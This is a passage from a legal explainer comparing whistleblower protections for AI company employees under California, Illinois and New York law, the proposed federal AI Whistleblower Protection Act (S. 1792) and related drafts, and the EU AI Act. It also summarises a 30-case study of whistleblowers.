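New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closely follows California's employee rules and amends the state's general Whistleblower Act. The final text of New York's RAISE Act (*S. 8828*) has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law.

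| | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 and Whistleblower Act | New York, section 740 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee | Any employee, former employee or individual contractor |
| How serious the danger must be | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | "Substantial and specific" | "Substantial and specific" |
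| Whether she must tell the employer first | No | No | Usually, before going to a public body |
| Explicit ban on contracts that prevent reports | Yes, for covered employees | Yes, for covered employees | No |

SB 315's own protection is slightly narrower than California's because it covers only risks from models above the 10^26 threshold. SB 315 also does not shift the burden of proof to the company, and it expressly creates no private right to sue. An Illinois employee would therefore probably do better under the Whistleblower Act, which protects anyone who in good faith tells a government agency, a supervisor or a board member about a substantial danger.

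SB 315 amends Illinois's Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against an employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the new AI law. Unlike the main protections in the same section, this one does not specify who must receive the report. An evaluator in Illinois could therefore argue that it protects an essay accusing her employer of lying about catastrophic risk. The company might answer that the provision requires an actual violation, since the neighbouring protections mention a good-faith *belief* and this one does not. It could also argue that the legislature meant the usual recipients. Even if she won, the provision would not protect an essay about a danger that broke no law. Large developers also do not have to publish and follow a safety framework in Illinois until 2028, so there will be fewer violations to disclose in the first year.

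New York's bill also originally protected employees: it would have required companies to post notices and allowed employees to seek injunctions (Whistleblower Network News, *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*). Governor Kathy Hochul later threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The compromise used much of California's wording but left out its whistleblower provisions. Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

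New York employees may not have lost much. Section 740 protects reports to any member of Congress or a state legislature, and a court can order reinstatement, lost wages and punitive damages (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). It does not protect an essay either, but the engineer outside the safety team would be better off in New York than in California. She would normally have to raise the danger with a supervisor first and give the company a reasonable chance to fix it, unless the danger were imminent and serious or she reasonably believed that her supervisor already knew and would not act.

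### The first year

From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must send the legislature and governor an annual report on disclosures from covered employees. The report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, but it should give some idea of how often people use the law.

SB 53 requires companies to tell covered staff about their rights, but it does not require them to publish the rules of their internal reporting channels. OpenAI published its expanded policy on raising concerns 11 days after the law took effect. The policy is broader than SB 53 in some ways, because it covers all staff and has no casualty threshold, so it would offer some reassurance to an engineer outside the safety team. However, OpenAI can change the policy, and she might find it harder to enforce than a statute.

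Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI shows how difficult it could be to decide who counts as a covered employee, though it will not test the new law because xAI dismissed him in September 2025, before the law took effect. According to BAM Law, Kim was one of the first members of xAI's post-training team. If the same thing happened now, xAI could argue that his job was to improve the model, while Kim could cite his safety findings as evidence that he also assessed its risks.

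SB 53 was in force when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni in October 2026, and as safety researchers they may well have been covered. But they describe sharing information with the evaluator METR and with other AI companies, neither of which the law lists as a recipient. A researcher cannot rely on SB 53 for protection if she sends her results directly to outside experts to check. She can report to the Attorney General, and LawAI argues that the Attorney General's office needs access to specialists who can evaluate what she sends.

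## The proposed federal law and Europe's rules

A bill before the US Senate would let almost anyone who works for an AI company report a dangerous model to the government, including engineers outside the safety team, whom SB 53 probably doesn't protect. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. The European Union already protects some AI staff who report breaches of its AI law and, in narrow circumstances, lets them go public.

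### Who could report what

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It sets no minimum size for the company or the model. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include a bank's loan-scoring software but excludes common products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

The bill protects reports of three kinds of problem:

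- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise obtain a state-of-the-art AI system

The bill protects an employee even if she is wrong, as long as her belief is reasonable. She can report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress without telling her employer first. The bill also protects her if she tells her supervisor, or a colleague she reasonably believes has the power to investigate or fix the problem.

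The security provision fits Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about weak security at OpenAI. Under S. 1792, he would not have needed to name a law the company was breaking to qualify for protection. OpenAI could still have argued that the memo's recipients did not qualify, since the bill refers to people "working for the employer" and an outside board member may not fit that description.

### Dangers that break no law

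The bill treats an unaddressed danger as an "AI violation" even if the company has broken no law. To show why this matters, Sayidali and colleagues use the example of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. They write that if an OpenAI employee had foreseen it and warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected her.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have experience with it. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep people safe, and the government fired her. In 2008, the Federal Circuit heard her case and told judges to consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. In 2010, it held that the law protected some of her statements.

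This test suits AI fairly well because judges can weigh a low probability against a very bad outcome. A researcher whose experiments suggest a 5% chance that a model will help someone carry out a deadly attack would have a reasonable argument, whereas UK law may require the danger to be probable. A warning only that advanced AI could end badly is probably not "specific" enough.

S. 1792 uses the same standard that applies to government employees but does not give AI staff the same choice of audience. The bill would not protect an AI researcher who spoke to a newspaper, as Chambers did.

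The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" also narrows the standard. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, note that the bill does not define it and that federal whistleblower law has not used it before. They worry that an employee would have to show that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. A company could then defend itself by pointing to almost any response, even a cosmetic one.

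The wording could cause particular trouble for early warnings. If an evaluator tells her manager about a danger the day she finds it, the company could argue that the bill does not protect this first report because the company has not yet had time to fail to respond. A court might reject that argument because accepting it would punish her for reporting promptly. Removing the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues suggest, would settle the question.

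### Remedies and the ban on waivers

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the US Secretary of Labor. If she had no final decision after 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

S. 1792 uses the complaint procedure that Congress wrote for airline workers. The burden of proof works as it does under California law in Satrajit Chatterjee's case. Workers have only 90 days to complain under this procedure. The bill sets much longer deadlines for lawsuits, up to ten years in some cases, but these may not help someone who missed the 90-day deadline.

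No contract could waive a whistleblower's rights under the proposed federal law, and a confidentiality clause could not take away her protection. A company also could not force her into arbitration first. This would considerably change the position of OpenAI's staff, whose arbitration agreement covers whistleblowing claims.

The bill is less clear about trade secrets. It forbids employers to discriminate against someone for a "lawful act", but does not say that reporting a trade secret is lawful. The federal trade secret immunity may not cover a report of a danger that breaks no law, which is also a problem under SB 53. Employees would be safer if the bill included its own immunity.

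Under the airline procedure, the Labor Department can order an employer to reinstate someone before a full hearing, so Gitau and colleagues may be too pessimistic when they object that the bill offers relief only after an employee wins. Courts have disagreed, however, about whether they can enforce such early orders under another law that uses the same procedure.

### Where the proposals stand

S. 1792 went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. In June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it and the matching House bill, H.R. 3460, as "introduced."

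Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, then tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. They submitted amendment 6115 on 24 June, and the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table" (Congressional Record, 2026), which means that senators could take it up later, not that they had voted on it. The two Armed Services committees still had the defence bill before them in early October, judging by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

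A third version is in a much larger proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also sponsors H.R. 3460, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They released it as a discussion draft on 4 June but had not formally introduced it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft's whistleblower section copies most of S. 1792, including the remedies and the ban on forced arbitration, but defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law.

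The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) also protects the disclosures described in the law for government employees, which include reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. This wording avoids the phrase about an appropriate response, but a company could argue over how rules written for civil servants apply to its staff. The draft also drops the separate protection for reports of weak security.

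The draft would also bar states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. General laws would survive, so section 1102.5 in California and section 740 in New York should remain enforceable. SB 53's employee protections are harder to classify. A company could argue that they regulate AI development because they apply only to AI developers, while an employee could answer that they regulate employment. If the company won, an evaluator in San Francisco would lose SB 53's protection and have to rely on the federal version.

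Obernolte and Trahan later introduced one part of the draft as a bill. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the bill would require audits and transparency reports from large developers. It is unclear whether it includes the whistleblower section.

As of December 2026, none of these protections appears to have become law. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters may have to reintroduce the legislation.

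### Arguments for and against

In 2025, 22 groups supporting S. 1792 told the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill that AI staff often see dangers before regulators do, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Senator Coons wants the bill to narrow the gap between what technology companies know about their products' risks and what the public knows (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

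Existing federal law does little to protect AI staff who report safety problems. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of publicly traded companies who report securities or shareholder fraud. An engineer who reports a dangerous model may not be reporting fraud. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that Congress has passed whistleblower laws for other risky industries, including nuclear power in 1978. LawAI has its own criteria for such a law and thinks S. 1792 meets almost all of them.

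Sayidali and colleagues call S. 1792 the strongest of the proposals but think that all of them miss some of the pressures that keep AI staff quiet. With Gitau, they had already suggested a long list of amendments to S. 1792 in July. Several concern who and what the bill covers:

- **Outside evaluators.** A researcher at an independent testing organisation may see a developer hide a bad result. If the developer does not pay her, she is probably not covered against retaliation by it.
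- **State law.** A report that a company has broken SB 53 would not count as a report of a legal violation, because the bill mentions only federal law.
- **Contracts that discourage reports.** S. 1792 stops a contract from removing an employee's rights, but does not ban the misleading contract itself. Gitau and colleagues want a rule like the SEC's, which forbids companies to impede reports.

They also want protection for equity and immigration status. They cite median self-reported pay for Anthropic engineers of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. "Double back pay" may not include shares an employee has not yet earned, so even a successful claim could leave her much worse off. An employee on a work visa could lose her right to stay in the country along with her job.

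No AI company seems to have published a detailed objection to S. 1792. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups have opposed the draft Great American AI Act. But the draft covers so much else that their opposition is little evidence of what they think of its whistleblower section.

A company could reasonably worry about leaks, because S. 1792 does not require employees to report in confidence. An employee could send details of a model's weaknesses to any member of Congress. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in Congress, so the company might have no remedy if a member read those details aloud there. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring confidential reports and secure channels, without limiting what staff may report.

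The objection to the vague wording is also fair. A company cannot easily train its managers to avoid an inappropriate response if nobody knows what counts as one. A company would have less reason to object to "substantial and specific danger", because case law on the phrase already exists, although courts would still have to decide what it means for an unreleased model.

### What 30 earlier cases suggest

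Evidence on what makes people report wrongdoing is limited, and little of it concerns AI. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers randomly selected from public lists by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews, news reports and academic work to record 58 details about each case.

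Many results are ranges because some details were missing. The lower figure counts only confirmed cases, and the higher one also includes every unknown case.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
| --- | --- |
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had at least a partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their jobs unjustly | 20–30% |
| Saw their careers suffer | 43–57% |
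| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. Alexander Turner's case fits this pattern. He spent months trying to change Google's policy before he resigned and published his account. The pattern also suggests that a law should protect people after their first report fails. S. 1792 would protect those who then go to the government, but not those who go to a journalist.

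Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favours famous people whose reports succeeded. Retaliation makes a better news story, so its true rate could be lower than 57%. But the sample also leaves out people who kept quiet because they expected retaliation. The low figure for anonymity is especially unreliable, since anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous.

The sample is also small. Even if it fairly represented all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%. And 43% of the cases involved government bodies, where the rules and the pressures on staff can differ greatly from those at a private AI company.

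The study can show how reporting often unfolds and what happens to people who report. But it does not compare people with and without protection like that in S. 1792, so it cannot show how often AI staff face retaliation or how many more would report under the bill. Beri and Baker also recommend financial rewards and a well-staffed office to handle reports, neither of which S. 1792 provides. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, so an AI office might need many staff just to find the useful ones.

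### How EU law protects AI staff

From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to anyone who reports a breach of the Act. The directive covers employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants. Each member country implements it through its own law, so a researcher in Dublin would rely on Irish law. Google DeepMind's London staff have to rely on the law of the UK, which is outside the EU.

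Under the directive, a researcher needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach. The breach need not have happened yet if it is very likely to, which helps when the company has not released the model. She can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. If her employer then penalizes her, it has to prove that it did so for a reason other than her report. No contract can waive these rights, and the directive, like S. 1792, explicitly applies that rule to arbitration agreements.

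The directive does not generally protect people who report dangers that break no law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may be a breach. Suppose an evaluator in Dublin finds that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and the company plans to release the model without addressing the risk. She can report this as a likely breach. If the company has done everything the law requires and she still thinks the remaining risk is too high, EU law may not protect her. Irish law might, because it also covers dangers to health or safety.

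She can send her report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In November 2025, the office opened an online channel that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets senders receive replies. According to Gitau and colleagues, Abra Ganz advised on setting up the channel and Karl Koch contributed expertise. Both are among the researchers who want to amend S. 1792.

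The directive also protects **going public** in two situations. In the first, she has already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. In the second, she can go public immediately if she reasonably believes one of these things:

- The breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
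- Reporting to an authority would bring a risk of retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

The Dublin evaluator could probably meet the first of these conditions if the release were days away. She would also need reasonable grounds to believe that each confidential detail she disclosed was necessary to reveal the breach. She could say that the model gives dangerous help with pathogens but could hardly justify publishing the prompts that produce that help.

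Gitau and colleagues want similar conditions in S. 1792, except that an internal report could be enough before an employee goes public. They call protecting direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in the United States, which is true only for private-sector employees, as Chambers's case shows. It would still be a large change for AI companies, whose contracts now forbid almost any disclosure to the press.

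The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring. The proposal did not delay the whistleblower protection, but staff cannot report a breach of a duty until that duty applies. The Act also excludes AI used only for military purposes, so it would not have helped Turner with most of his objections to the Pentagon contract.

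A researcher in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office too, since her employer probably sells its models in the EU. But she would find it hard to use European employment law against an American company that fired her in California.

| | S. 1792 | Great American AI Act draft | EU rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danger that breaks no law | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | Probably, through the law for government employees | Generally no, though national law may go further |
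| Report to government without telling the employer first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Going public | No | No | In narrow circumstances |
| Position in December 2026 | Not law | Not law | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 |

### Side projects and criticism

None of these laws gives staff ownership of what they make. Under S. 1792, the engineer who wrote a deception detector on her weekends could show it to a member of Congress if it revealed a danger that her employer was ignoring. If she worked in Dublin, the directive would also protect her from a copyright claim over a protected report. But if her contract or the law gave her employer ownership of the detector, she would still need permission to release it.

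They do not create a general right to criticise an employer either. The San Francisco researcher's essay, which argues that her company rushes its safety testing, would get no protection from S. 1792 even if every word were true. To be protected in the EU, the essay would have to disclose a breach and meet the conditions for going public. If it used only public facts and accused the company of nothing illegal, her freedom to publish it would depend mostly on her contract and on how her employer reacted.
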